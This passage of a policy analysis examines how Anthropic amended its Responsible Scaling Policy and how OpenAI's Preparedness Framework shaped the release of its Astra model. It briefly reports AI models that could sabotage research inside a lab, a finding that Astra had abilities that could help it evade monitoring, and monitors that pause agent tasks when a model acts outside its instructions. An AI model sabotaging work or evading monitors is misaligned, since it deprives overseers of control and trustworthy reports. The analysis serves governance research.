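| Before | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" |
| After | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |

The new wording replaced an "and" with an "or". Suppose an engineer with access to the systems that run a model copies the weights and sells them. The old standard required protection against this engineer because no foreign government is involved. The new standard doesn't, because it excludes sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defined as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard now covers only employees who have no such access and can't request it. Anthropic hasn't published how many employees are in each group.

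Under the amendment clause, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, then the scaling officer, would have proposed the change and the board would have approved it. There is no public record of the vote or of the trust's advice.

Anthropic explained the change in the policy's changelog. For weapons, it worried about many people using an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft. It thought the few employees able to steal the weights did not change the risk much. For automated AI research, it worried about models sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

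The argument about research is sound, but the one about weapons is weaker. A single thief who posted the weights online would give large numbers of people a model without safeguards, and Anthropic couldn't take it back, whereas a company can patch a jailbreak. Having few potential thieves makes this outcome less likely but no less severe.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, eight days later. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company said it had anticipated this when it launched its previous model, and had applied the protections before it was sure Opus 4 needed them. This caution doesn't look like an attempt to dodge the rules, though Anthropic had less choice than its account suggests, because the policy required it to treat a model as past a threshold if it couldn't show otherwise. Anthropic had also had months to amend the footnote, and did so in the last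 two weeks before the release.

The old wording could have delayed Opus 4 only if Anthropic didn't already meet it, and the company hasn't disclosed whether it did. If it didn't, the chief executive and the scaling officer could have approved interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those had also failed, the policy would have required Anthropic to delete the weights. An analyst should record that the company eased a requirement eight days before first relying on it, and mark the effect on the release as "unknown".

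### February 2026: the promise to pause

Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy replaced version 2.2 on 24 February 2026 and made substantial changes. The table compares the two versions.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| General promise | "not to train or deploy" models able to cause catastrophe without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | Company plans, plus industry recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone |
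| Training a model that needs stronger security | "we will pause training" until the security is in place and sufficient | "We will delay" in two competitive situations |
| A released model whose protections fall short | Withdraw it and substitute a weaker model | No matching duty |
| A model that dramatically speeds up AI research | Security able to stop theft by states, at a minimum | Security research, logging, alignment tests and an outside review |
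| When the board and trust learn of a decision | Before the company goes ahead | Promptly after executives approve a Risk Report |

In most of the rows, a plan or a report replaces a condition on training or release. Under the old information rule in the last row, directors heard about a decision to deploy a model past a threshold while they could still prevent it. The new rule follows the schedule of the Risk Reports, which isn't tied to launches.

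The rewrite also added duties, including the Risk Reports, a safety roadmap with dated goals, and the joint approval for decisions that depend heavily on rivals' conduct. The amendment clause stayed the same, so it required the chief executive and the scaling officer to propose version 3.0 and the board to approve it in consultation with the trust. As in 2025, no record of the vote is public.

Anthropic's first reason was that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved "overly rigid", and that it couldn't specify years ahead which tests would settle whether a model was dangerous. It also argued that a careful lab pausing alone would let careless rivals set the pace.

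Anthropic's argument about knowledge justifies replacing a list of controls with a general standard, but not dropping the duty to pause until the standard is met. Anthropic cited competition as its reason for dropping that duty, but acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It removed an unconditional promise because the promise might become harmful later.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some readers to be upset at losing what he called a "binding ourselves to the mast" feeling, a reference to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. According to Karnofsky, the policy had never bound Anthropic that way. Anthropic could always revise it, and earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments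 if other developers didn't make similar ones.

A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong replied that a promise that depended on rivals could have been written that way from the start. The commenter had read the old text as unconditional and called the move to a conditional policy "massive".

Karnofsky is right that the old policy could be revised, as anyone who read its amendment clause knew. But the commenter describes what changed more accurately. If the company warns that it may relax its rules if rivals behave recklessly, outsiders can check whether the rivals have done so. Anthropic relaxed its rules before it claimed that rivals had behaved recklessly.

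Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expected from future models. Version 2.2 of its policy had a similar threshold and would have required security against state-backed thieves once a model reached it. The current policy does not require such security before release. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models that month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described the company's recent voluntary actions as steps "which we hope to formalize over time". On 2 December, Anthropic still listed July's version 3.4 as the current policy, so executives could end the pause without amending the policy.

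### The November 2026 statement

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized the best-known attack on these changes, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories say that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, sets out the center's three charges: that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

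More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, as well as people who want AI built as fast as possible. Some signatories have ties to other AI companies. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, has advised xAI. These ties are a reason to check the charges against the documents, which is easy for the charge about pausing.

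That charge is accurate, except that Anthropic kept a duty to delay in two situations. "Quietly" is unfair to the February version, which Anthropic publicly announced, called a comprehensive rewrite and explained. The word fits the 2025 changes better. Anthropic logged the change on insiders as "a minor revision". In March of that year, it had also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. The entry on its website mentions only the replacement commitment, although the changelog in the current policy records both.

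Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) adds that the rewrite removed "key tripwires" for self-improving AI. This is partly right. Version 2.2 had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to make a case that it had reduced the risks of misaligned models to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that its latest model hadn't crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, Version 3.0 removed the threshold. It kept much of the analysis by requiring Risk Reports to analyse the danger of sabotage by models, but an unconvincing analysis would no longer put Anthropic in breach.

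### What law and outside pledges add

Three outside instruments now affect how labs rewrite or apply their frameworks.

| Instrument | What it requires | Force |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Review the framework at least yearly; publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days | Binding on large developers |
| EU code of practice | Record how and why the framework changed; give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days; assign responsibility for risk | Voluntary to sign, but the AI Act behind it binds |
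| White House accord | Safety team, auditor, internal standards and a board review | Voluntary |

SB 53 makes it a legal duty to give reasons for a change, which none of the three frameworks does, but it barely restricts timing. A lab could amend its framework on 1 March, release a model on 5 March and publish the change and its justification on 31 March. Anthropic's own rule is stricter, requiring publication by the date the change takes effect. The law also doesn't require the justification to be good, and the developer is the first to judge whether a change is "material". A lab that regarded the 2025 footnote as minor might not have reported it.

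It is unclear which of a lab's documents SB 53 covers. Anthropic, like OpenAI, addresses legal requirements in separate compliance documents. If the law covers only those, either lab could loosen its better-known policy without having to explain the change to California.

The EU code goes further, requiring signatories to define responsibilities for the gravest risks at every level of the organization. A board committee or a suitable independent body oversees how the company manages these risks, named managers are responsible for managing them, and others support and monitor this work and provide assurance that it is effective. The company must give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power. If a signatory amended its rules to abolish a safety committee, it would therefore have to show who had taken over the committee's duties. A company may leave the code, but it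 would then have to show the European Commission another way it complies with the AI Act. The code doesn't give the Commission a vote on companies' amendments.

The White House accord of September 2026 came without dates. In December the six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

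- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

In Ostrom's terms, the first deadline mostly creates positions. These could make a convenient amendment more visible, since an auditor who knew the old standard would notice a weaker one. But the companies write the standards, and nothing in the reported commitments prevents them from changing the standards before the auditor arrives. Stan also notes that the auditors have no set date to finish. The board review is only an aim, and the pledges as a whole have no legal force.

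### The case for letting frameworks change

Some rules should be removed. The first version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold buffer, meaning that tests should give warning well before a model scaled up by that factor could become dangerous. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish this, because nobody could yet make such predictions with confidence. It removed the requirement, which would have encouraged staff to invent a number. Outsiders can help find such flaws, as in April 2026, when the company clarified its threshold for automated research after readers pointed out that the wording was ambiguous.

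Amendments can also make a policy stricter. Later that month, Anthropic gave the trust the power to approve the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, having previously only consulted it. A lab can also do harm by failing to amend its policy. OpenAI promised to revise its framework before any model reached Critical, but it hadn't finished when Astra arrived.

The opposing argument, that a rule doesn't constrain anyone who can rewrite it at will, is too strong. Legislatures can repeal their own laws, but those laws still shape what governments do in the meantime, because repeal takes time, votes and public argument. Similarly, a safety framework constrains a lab more the harder it is to amend. Anthropic's February rewrite needed the board's approval, and the company was still losing support over it nine months later. The 2025 footnote went through the same formal procedure and attracted much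 less attention.

The argument is therefore strongest where the person bound by a rule can change it alone, which describes OpenAI's written rules better than Anthropic's. Both amendments examined here are Anthropic's, but that may be because it discloses enough for critics to find them. It publishes old versions, marked-up comparisons and a changelog, and its latest Risk Report has a section on changes to the policy.

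### Telling revision from evasion

A rule change is a revision if the lab has learned something since adopting the old rule that shows the rule was wrong, and if it would have made the change even if models already in testing had stayed under the old rule. It is an evasion if the lab's reasons were already available when it adopted the old rule and the change allows an imminent launch that the old rule would have blocked.

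The second question is hypothetical for past amendments, so the table asks instead whether a model then in preparation benefited.

| Amendment | Newly learned | Did a pending model benefit? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024: sixfold buffer removed | Testers couldn't predict it reliably | Not known | Probably revision |
| May 2025: more insiders excluded | Nothing cited | Possibly Opus 4 | Suspected evasion, unproven |
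| February 2026: duty to pause made conditional | A forecast about rivals | None shown | An openly weaker promise |
| July 2026: research threshold reworded | An ambiguous case found in discussion | Unlikely | Revision |

The July change shows why an amendment can't be judged only by whether it makes a threshold easier or harder to cross. Anthropic made the threshold harder to cross by excluding cases in which overall progress was steady or slowing. The company's own figures showed progress speeding up, so the exclusion didn't help it, although such a change looks suspicious from a company close to the threshold. Four months later, Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold.

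Anthropic's February 2026 decision fits neither label well. The company decided that it was no longer willing to promise to pause on its own. It had not discovered that pausing was useless as a safety measure, so calling the decision a lesson learned would hide a change in what the company is prepared to give up.

A lab could build the test into its amendment clause. Changes that tighten a safeguard would take effect at once, while changes that loosen a safeguard would apply only to models whose testing began at least 90 days after publication. Under this clause, Anthropic could still have rewritten its footnote in May 2025, but it would have had to launch Opus 4 under the old footnote. The drawback is that a badly designed rule would sometimes hold back a safe model for months. The clause could allow exceptions for such cases if somebody outside management, such as Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's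 Safety and Security Committee, had to approve each one and publish the reasons before the release.

Anthropic has adopted a mild version of this idea for its safety roadmap. It promises to "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and target date of each goal that the company completes or meaningfully changes. Anthropic has made no equivalent promise about the Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the commitments that could delay a model.

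## Testing whether a rule held back a release: OpenAI's Astra

A lab can keep a strict safety rule for years without the rule changing a release. To tell whether a rule made a difference, an analyst has to compare what the lab did with what it would probably have done without the rule. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, proposes an independent research institute that would, among other things, assess whether safety frameworks constrain labs.

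OpenAI's Astra is a good test case. In August 2026 the company said it was slowing development because the model might have crossed the highest threshold in its Preparedness Framework. It released Astra 27 days later.

### Five possible outcomes

A rule can affect a release in several ways, and the evidence needed differs for each.

| Outcome | What the analyst has to show |
|---|---|
| No effect | The lab would have released the same model on the same day and terms |
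| Added paperwork | Staff wrote or published documents they would otherwise have skipped, but users got the same model on the same day |
| Changed conditions | The rule altered who got the model, what it would do for them, or the safeguards around it |
| Changed date | The model came out earlier or later than it otherwise would have |
| Release stopped | The lab gave up on releasing the model |

One rule can change both the conditions and the date of a release, so a coder should record each separately. If a model is still on hold when the study ends, the coder should record the delay up to that day, because the lab may yet release it. Measuring a delay also requires a baseline, such as a launch date that managers had set before the rule applied. Without one, an analyst may be able to show that a delay happened but not how long it was.

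Executives who saw alarming test results might hold back a model even if no policy required it. The test should therefore compare what they did with what they would have done given the same results, customers and competitors but no written threshold.

### Evidence a claim must pass and evidence that nearly proves it

Process tracing is a method for testing a causal claim about a single case. The analyst works out what evidence should exist if each explanation is true, then looks for it. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named two of these tests.

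A hoop test checks a condition that must hold for a claim to be true. If OpenAI's framework delayed Astra, the framework must have been in force at the time, and the people deciding must have known about the threshold before they changed their plans. Failing either test would rule out the claim, but passing both would only weakly support it.

Finding a smoking gun nearly proves a claim, but failing to find one doesn't refute it. An example would be a memo from early August in which the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) told executives to postpone a scheduled launch because the safeguards fell short of the framework. Companies rarely publish such memos, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that the rule didn't hold back the release.

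Most evidence is weaker than a smoking gun. Bayes' rule shows how far it should move an analyst. Suppose the analyst starts with a probability of 0.5 that the framework delayed Astra, and then learns that OpenAI cited the framework when it announced the slowdown. The analyst judges this to have a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true. If the claim is false, the probability is 0.4, since a company that was late for other reasons might still prefer to credit its safety policy. The updated probability is:

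(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67

These numbers are only illustrative, as are those in the next table, which also starts from 0.5.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | If it is false | Probability of the claim if the evidence turns up | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Smoking gun | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

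Evidence that is twice as likely if a claim is true as if it is false doubles the odds of the claim. Five independent pieces of such evidence would raise the odds from 1:1 to 32:1, a probability of 0.97. But five blog posts in which a company repeats the same account are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. This matters for Astra because most of what outsiders know about it comes from OpenAI.

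### Astra from August to September 2026

The slowdown began before anyone had classified Astra. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference in the first week of August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

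On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before after several days of evaluations. It paused internal Astra work that didn't meet new security requirements. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* noted that OpenAI had set no launch date. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company still intended to release the model eventually.

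On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as were many Astra workloads that it had not yet moved to more secure systems.

**28 August.** OpenAI restarted the large run.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. It wrote that it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" while it strengthened protections, which were now good enough for release.

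On 3 September, OpenAI released the model and published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Access began with a limited set of organizations in Daybreak, the company's programme for cyber defenders. OpenAI planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users and developers "over the coming days" (quoted in Willison, *GPT‑6 Astra*, 2026).

Most users got a version of Astra with restricted hacking abilities. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that this version would do defensive work, such as reviewing code for flaws, but would not create exploits, programs that take advantage of them. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4 percent of tasks that asked for a demonstration exploit, compared with 92 percent with Daybreak Blue, the access level for vetted defenders. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced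 security work, with wider Daybreak Blue access to follow.

OpenAI also began monitoring customers' use of Astra for signs that the model was acting outside their instructions. If the monitor detects a serious problem, it can pause a task in ChatGPT until the user reviews it, or end a developer's task running through OpenAI's API. The company warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

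Part of this arrangement predated Astra. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed only 5 percent of the exploit tasks in its standard version and 90 percent with Daybreak Blue. A coder should therefore attribute only the new measures to the Critical finding: monitoring customers, opening advanced access more slowly, and strengthening the training to refuse harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of adversarial cyber prompts, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

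### What the framework required and what OpenAI did

OpenAI's framework requires a full halt on development until the company has specified safeguards for a Critical model. Instead of imposing that halt, OpenAI paused the work that fell short of its new requirements and continued the training and evaluations that met them.

Whether this broke the rule depends partly on when the duty to halt began. The duty applies once a model has reached the Critical threshold, and OpenAI did not confirm that Astra had reached it until 1 September, after strengthening its controls. But OpenAI's practice is to treat a model as past a threshold when it can't rule that out, and by that standard the duty began on 7 August.

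OpenAI's best defence is that it only had to specify the safeguards, not finish building them. On 7 August it listed isolated test environments, limits on network access and tools, encryption of the model's weights, extra monitoring and sandboxed execution. If that list counts as a specification, the halt on any work that complied could end the day it began.

The list looks thin for that purpose because it named types of control without stating how strong they had to be. On 18 August OpenAI said it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements for research over the previous weeks. The halt clause is best coded as "adjusted", because OpenAI replaced a halt on development with a pause on work that didn't comply. OpenAI may have had a detailed internal standard by 7 August, in which case "followed" would be fairer.

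OpenAI did set out aims for Critical safeguards before the release. On 1 September it wrote that these safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra against well-protected critical systems, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. These aims don't state a level of assurance, a weakness that *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* identified in version 2 of the framework. The 91.5 percent refusal rate measures the model without the other safeguards around it, but the framework gives no standard for judging whether even the whole system's success rate was high enough.

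OpenAI also released Astra without the framework update that it had expected to make before any model reached Critical, as its later documents show:

- On 18 August, the company wrote that it "will evolve" the framework.
- On 1 September, its announcement that Astra was Critical linked to the April 2025 version.
- On 3 September, the system card applied version 2's definition of Critical cyber ability.
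- On 28 September, after the release, OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices" for training.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's practice of using safeguards in research, internal use and public release. OpenAI does not appear to have published version 3 of the framework by early December.

Because version 2 uses the word "expect", missing the update was a failed plan rather than a breach. But it left outsiders without Critical standards from 2025 to compare Astra's safeguards with, and OpenAI had to work out what safeguards were sufficient while the release of a valuable model depended on the answer. Standards from 2025 might have been badly outdated, though, and the Hugging Face attack exposed weaknesses that OpenAI had not planned for.

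### The threshold or the Hugging Face attack

The attack is the strongest rival explanation for the slowdown. It happened weeks before the Astra finding and would have given OpenAI reasons to tighten security even without thresholds in its framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the framework's revision to both events, but the individual steps are easier to attribute to one or the other.

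| Step | Likelier cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pause of research runs with code or internet tools | Attack | OpenAI acted immediately after the attack, before it classified Astra |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Attack | OpenAI's 1 September account gives this reason |
| Monitoring of training and tests that use tools | Attack | It also covers GPT-5.6 Sol, which is below Critical |
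| Monitoring of all other tool use by Astra inside OpenAI | Threshold | OpenAI added it on making the finding |
| Pause of Astra work that missed the new requirements | Mainly threshold | OpenAI announced it with the finding |
| Hold on the largest training run | Both | OpenAI cited both dangers |
| Monitoring of customers' use of Astra | Mainly threshold | Two later models below Critical launched with older safeguards |

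OpenAI later tied the two-week pause to the attack. Observers might credit this step to the threshold more easily than the others, because OpenAI disclosed it in a post that discussed both events. Since the pause included some training for Astra, the attack may have delayed the model too. The hold on the largest run probably didn't delay this release, because that run was for future versions of Astra.

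The final row draws on a comparison with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI released on 22 September and classed as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI released them after the same attack and under the same public scrutiny, but gave them the safeguards it had used for the GPT-5.6 models. If the attack alone had led OpenAI to strengthen its protections for customers, these models should have received similar protections.

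OpenAI's analysis of the attack supports the same conclusion. The company believes that the production safeguards it had reduced for the test would have prevented the attack. The attack was therefore a good reason to secure training and testing, but a weaker reason to change the terms for customers. Fortune (2026) nevertheless linked OpenAI's new launch strategy to both the attack and the growing power of its models. OpenAI also had a reputation to repair after news coverage of the AI break-in.

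The comparison with Sol and Luna can separate the effect of the attack from that of Astra's ability, but it can't show whether the rule had an effect of its own. Sol and Luna are weaker than Astra, so a careful company with no written threshold might also have given them lighter safeguards.

OpenAI's classification of Astra is better evidence for the rule. The first part of the Critical definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's experts tested Astra on a browser and an operating system. It took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security lab, found more flaws in real products but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

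A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have argued that two systems aren't "many", and cited Irregular's results. OpenAI chose the stricter classification, which brought extra duties. This suggests that its staff took the threshold seriously, although the label may also have had some promotional value.

### Four other explanations

**The product wasn't finished.** OpenAI called Astra an "upcoming" model on 7 August and had announced no launch date, so it may have spent some of the 27 days on work it would have done anyway. This explanation fits the evidence well. OpenAI said that the safeguards delayed the release, and this explanation conflicts with that only if the safeguards were the sole cause. Even if Astra had been ready on 7 August, the finding could have delayed it by at most 27 days, and the true figure is probably lower.

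A shortage of computing power might explain the few days between admitting Astra's first users and the rest, but it is a poor explanation for the main restrictions. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialized chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and the staged launch could have helped it manage demand. But a shortage would be a reason to limit all heavy use, whereas OpenAI restricted hacking in particular and planned to admit every paying customer within days. It also added monitoring that uses a lot of computing power.

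A desire for publicity could explain why OpenAI announced the delay, but not why it put a large training run on hold or sold customers a model that sometimes stops legitimate work. Calling a model dangerous can advertise how powerful it is, and OpenAI gave the story to Axios first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for expected stock market listings. OpenAI later said that its pause in training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). That is OpenAI's own assessment, but customers can see the restrictions on the model for themselves.

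OpenAI appears to have planned the delay before telling the government, which is evidence against the explanation that the government asked for it. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". This statement is more useful than another company post because the official is one of the few sources on the decision from outside OpenAI. It doesn't rule out that executives expected pressure and acted early, since the Trump administration was developing a voluntary process for reviewing models before release.

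Pressure may also have come from staff. Several senior safety employees had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused. Altman's public explanation was also broader than the threshold. He wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". An executive who believed that was happening might have slowed down without any framework.

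A combination of these explanations fits the whole pattern better than any one of them alone. The attack had already made OpenAI slow its research. The threshold then gave it a reason to treat Astra differently from its other models, and ordinary development work may have taken up part of the same period. The framework seems to have influenced whether OpenAI responded more than how it responded, since the company devised most of the response in August.

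### Coding the Astra findings

In the table, "high" confidence means that one new document would be unlikely to overturn the finding, and "moderate" means that one plausibly could.

| Finding | Rule type | Coding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI treated Astra as Critical | Scope | Followed | High |
| OpenAI continued some development while pausing the rest | Choice | Adjusted | Moderate |
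| The threshold changed the conditions of release | Scope | Changed conditions | Moderate |
| The threshold delayed the release | Scope and choice | Changed date, by 27 days at most | Moderate; the length is unknown |
| The SAG advised and company leaders decided | Aggregation | Followed | Moderate |
| OpenAI published its tests and safeguards at launch | Information | Followed | High |
| OpenAI did not update the framework first | Choice (a plan, not a duty) | Not carried out | High |

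The evidence that the rule changed the conditions of Astra's release is slightly stronger than the evidence that it changed the date. OpenAI's framework lists gradual release to wider groups and restricting dangerous abilities to trusted users as possible safeguards, so Astra's access terms match the written policy. The evidence for a delay comes almost entirely from OpenAI's statement, and there is no public launch plan to compare it with.

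The aggregation finding comes from one sentence in the system card, where OpenAI wrote that an internal report on safeguards informed the SAG's recommendation and the leaders' decision that the safeguards were sufficient. This is evidence that OpenAI followed its usual procedure, but not that the SAG held anything back. The reported delays that the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) formally requested can't include Astra's, because the SSC's chair testified about them in May.

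The delay also wasn't long enough for every outside test. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but the institute had limited time and couldn't finish testing the model as an agent. An open-ended commitment to resolve such doubts before release would probably have delayed Astra longer.

A launch calendar from July or the SAG's written recommendation could change these codes. The calendar would show how much time the finding added, and the recommendation would show whether the SAG's members had wanted to wait longer. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack might reveal some of this material, since many of the same security decisions affected Astra.

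### The withdrawn GPT-6.1 release

Later in September, OpenAI appears to have held back another model. On 29 September, Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that GPT-6.1 was likely to face delays. The report supports a provisional entry of "changed date". It doesn't establish who made the decision, which rule they applied, or what happened to the model afterwards, so a coder should enter "unknown" for all three.

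The Astra case does not fill these gaps, because "security worries" could refer to the model's hacking ability, a flaw in the product, or complaints from customers. The first would probably fall under the Preparedness Framework, while executives could deal with the other two under their ordinary authority. The SSC could have ordered a halt over any of the three if it considered it a safety or security problem.

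If reporters would have written the same headline whether the SAG, the SSC or the chief executive had prompted the withdrawal, then under Bayes' rule the headline is not evidence for any one of these explanations over the others. An analyst who began with a probability of 0.5 that a written safety rule was responsible should stay at 0.5.

The change log in the Astra system card records additions for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September and for an agent product called dots on 29 September, but none for GPT-6.1. The missing entry is consistent with OpenAI having withdrawn the release, but the company could also have planned a separate card. To conclude that a rule held back the release, an analyst would need a dated finding about the model, a decision that cited the rule, and evidence that managers had intended to launch until they received the finding.

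## Anthropic's restricted and delayed models

OpenAI had a written threshold for the ability that worried it in Astra. Anthropic has held models back both under a rule and without one, so its record lets researchers compare the two within a single company.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025

In mid-February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team messaged Dario Amodei on Slack. They feared that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company was about to release, could help people make bioweapons if it lacked the right safeguards. Bloomberg Businessweek reported this three months later in a feature that Bloomberg Law also published as *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025).

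Anthropic's testers, who were at a security conference in Santa Cruz, set up in a hotel room with experts from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and Amodei joined by video. The staff offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours to keep the launch date. Amodei recalls replying, "If you do that, you will not do a good job," and telling them to take longer. After almost a week they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it a little later than planned.

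The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy applied to the new model. Anthropic had released all its earlier models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) or below, which required no special protections against help with weapons. If the tests had put the new model at ASL-3, the company would have had to strengthen its safeguards first. Until then, it would have had to take interim measures, such as weakening the model, blocking certain answers or not releasing it.

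The policy explains why the test result mattered, but not why the testing took almost a week. It doesn't appear to have set a minimum testing time, so the staff's 72-hour plan would probably have complied. If that plan would have kept the launch on schedule, and nothing else was delaying the model, Amodei's decision delayed the launch by about four days at most.

Without the policy, a warning from senior staff about bioweapons would probably still have led to some tests. But executives could have run them after the launch, or decided for themselves what to do about a bad result. The episode is best coded as "changed date", with the rule and Amodei's choice as joint causes.

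That coding warrants moderate confidence. Much of the account comes from Amodei, who had an interest in appearing careful. But Anthropic also included an extensive analysis under the policy in the model's system card, so it discussed the policy without a journalist's prompting. The delay also came at a difficult time for Anthropic, which was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion while competitors rushed out their own models. Amodei called the delay "painful".

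### ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Perrigo (2025) reports in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that, in the company's tests, the model had advised novices on producing biological weapons more effectively than earlier models. Jared Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic wasn't claiming to know the model was risky, but that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

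One of ASL-3's two parts, the deployment standard, was meant to stop users from getting help with weapons. *Activating ASL3 protections* describes classifiers, separate programs that check conversations as they happen and block a narrow range of dangerous information. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways around them.

The security standard was meant to stop thieves from copying the model's weights. Its controls included requiring two people to authorize access to the weights and limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them. The speed limit works because weights are very large files. Copying a hypothetical one terabyte of weights at one megabyte a second would take more than 11 days, which would give security staff time to notice.

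The policy let Anthropic release an ASL-3 model as soon as both standards were in place. By the time Opus 4 was ready, the company had spent months preparing, and it had eased the security standard's rule on insiders eight days earlier. The policy therefore changed what users could get from the model and how Anthropic guarded it, but gave the company no reason to withhold the model. The policy would have stopped the launch only if the protections had been missing and interim measures had failed.

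Anthropic also launched Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day, under the older ASL-2 protections. The two models had the same maker, market and public scrutiny, so the difference in safeguards probably came from the classification. But as with Astra and OpenAI's weaker models, a careful company with no written levels might also have guarded its stronger model more heavily.

Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on the company by requiring ASL-3 unless it could show that the model was below the threshold. Without that rule, a company that merely suspected a danger could easily have put off classifiers until it had firmer evidence, because they use computing power and sometimes block legitimate biologists. "Changed conditions" therefore deserves fairly high confidence.

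It is unknown whether work on ASL-3 affected the launch date. Three days before the launch, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Anthropic, like Google, Meta and OpenAI, was behind schedule on its largest models. The ASL-3 work may have contributed to the delay, but so may ordinary technical problems.

The checks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet better fit Perrigo's description of the launch as the policy's "first real test". Anthropic didn't yet have ASL-3 protections ready in February, so a bad result could have delayed the model for much longer.

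### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5, April to June 2026

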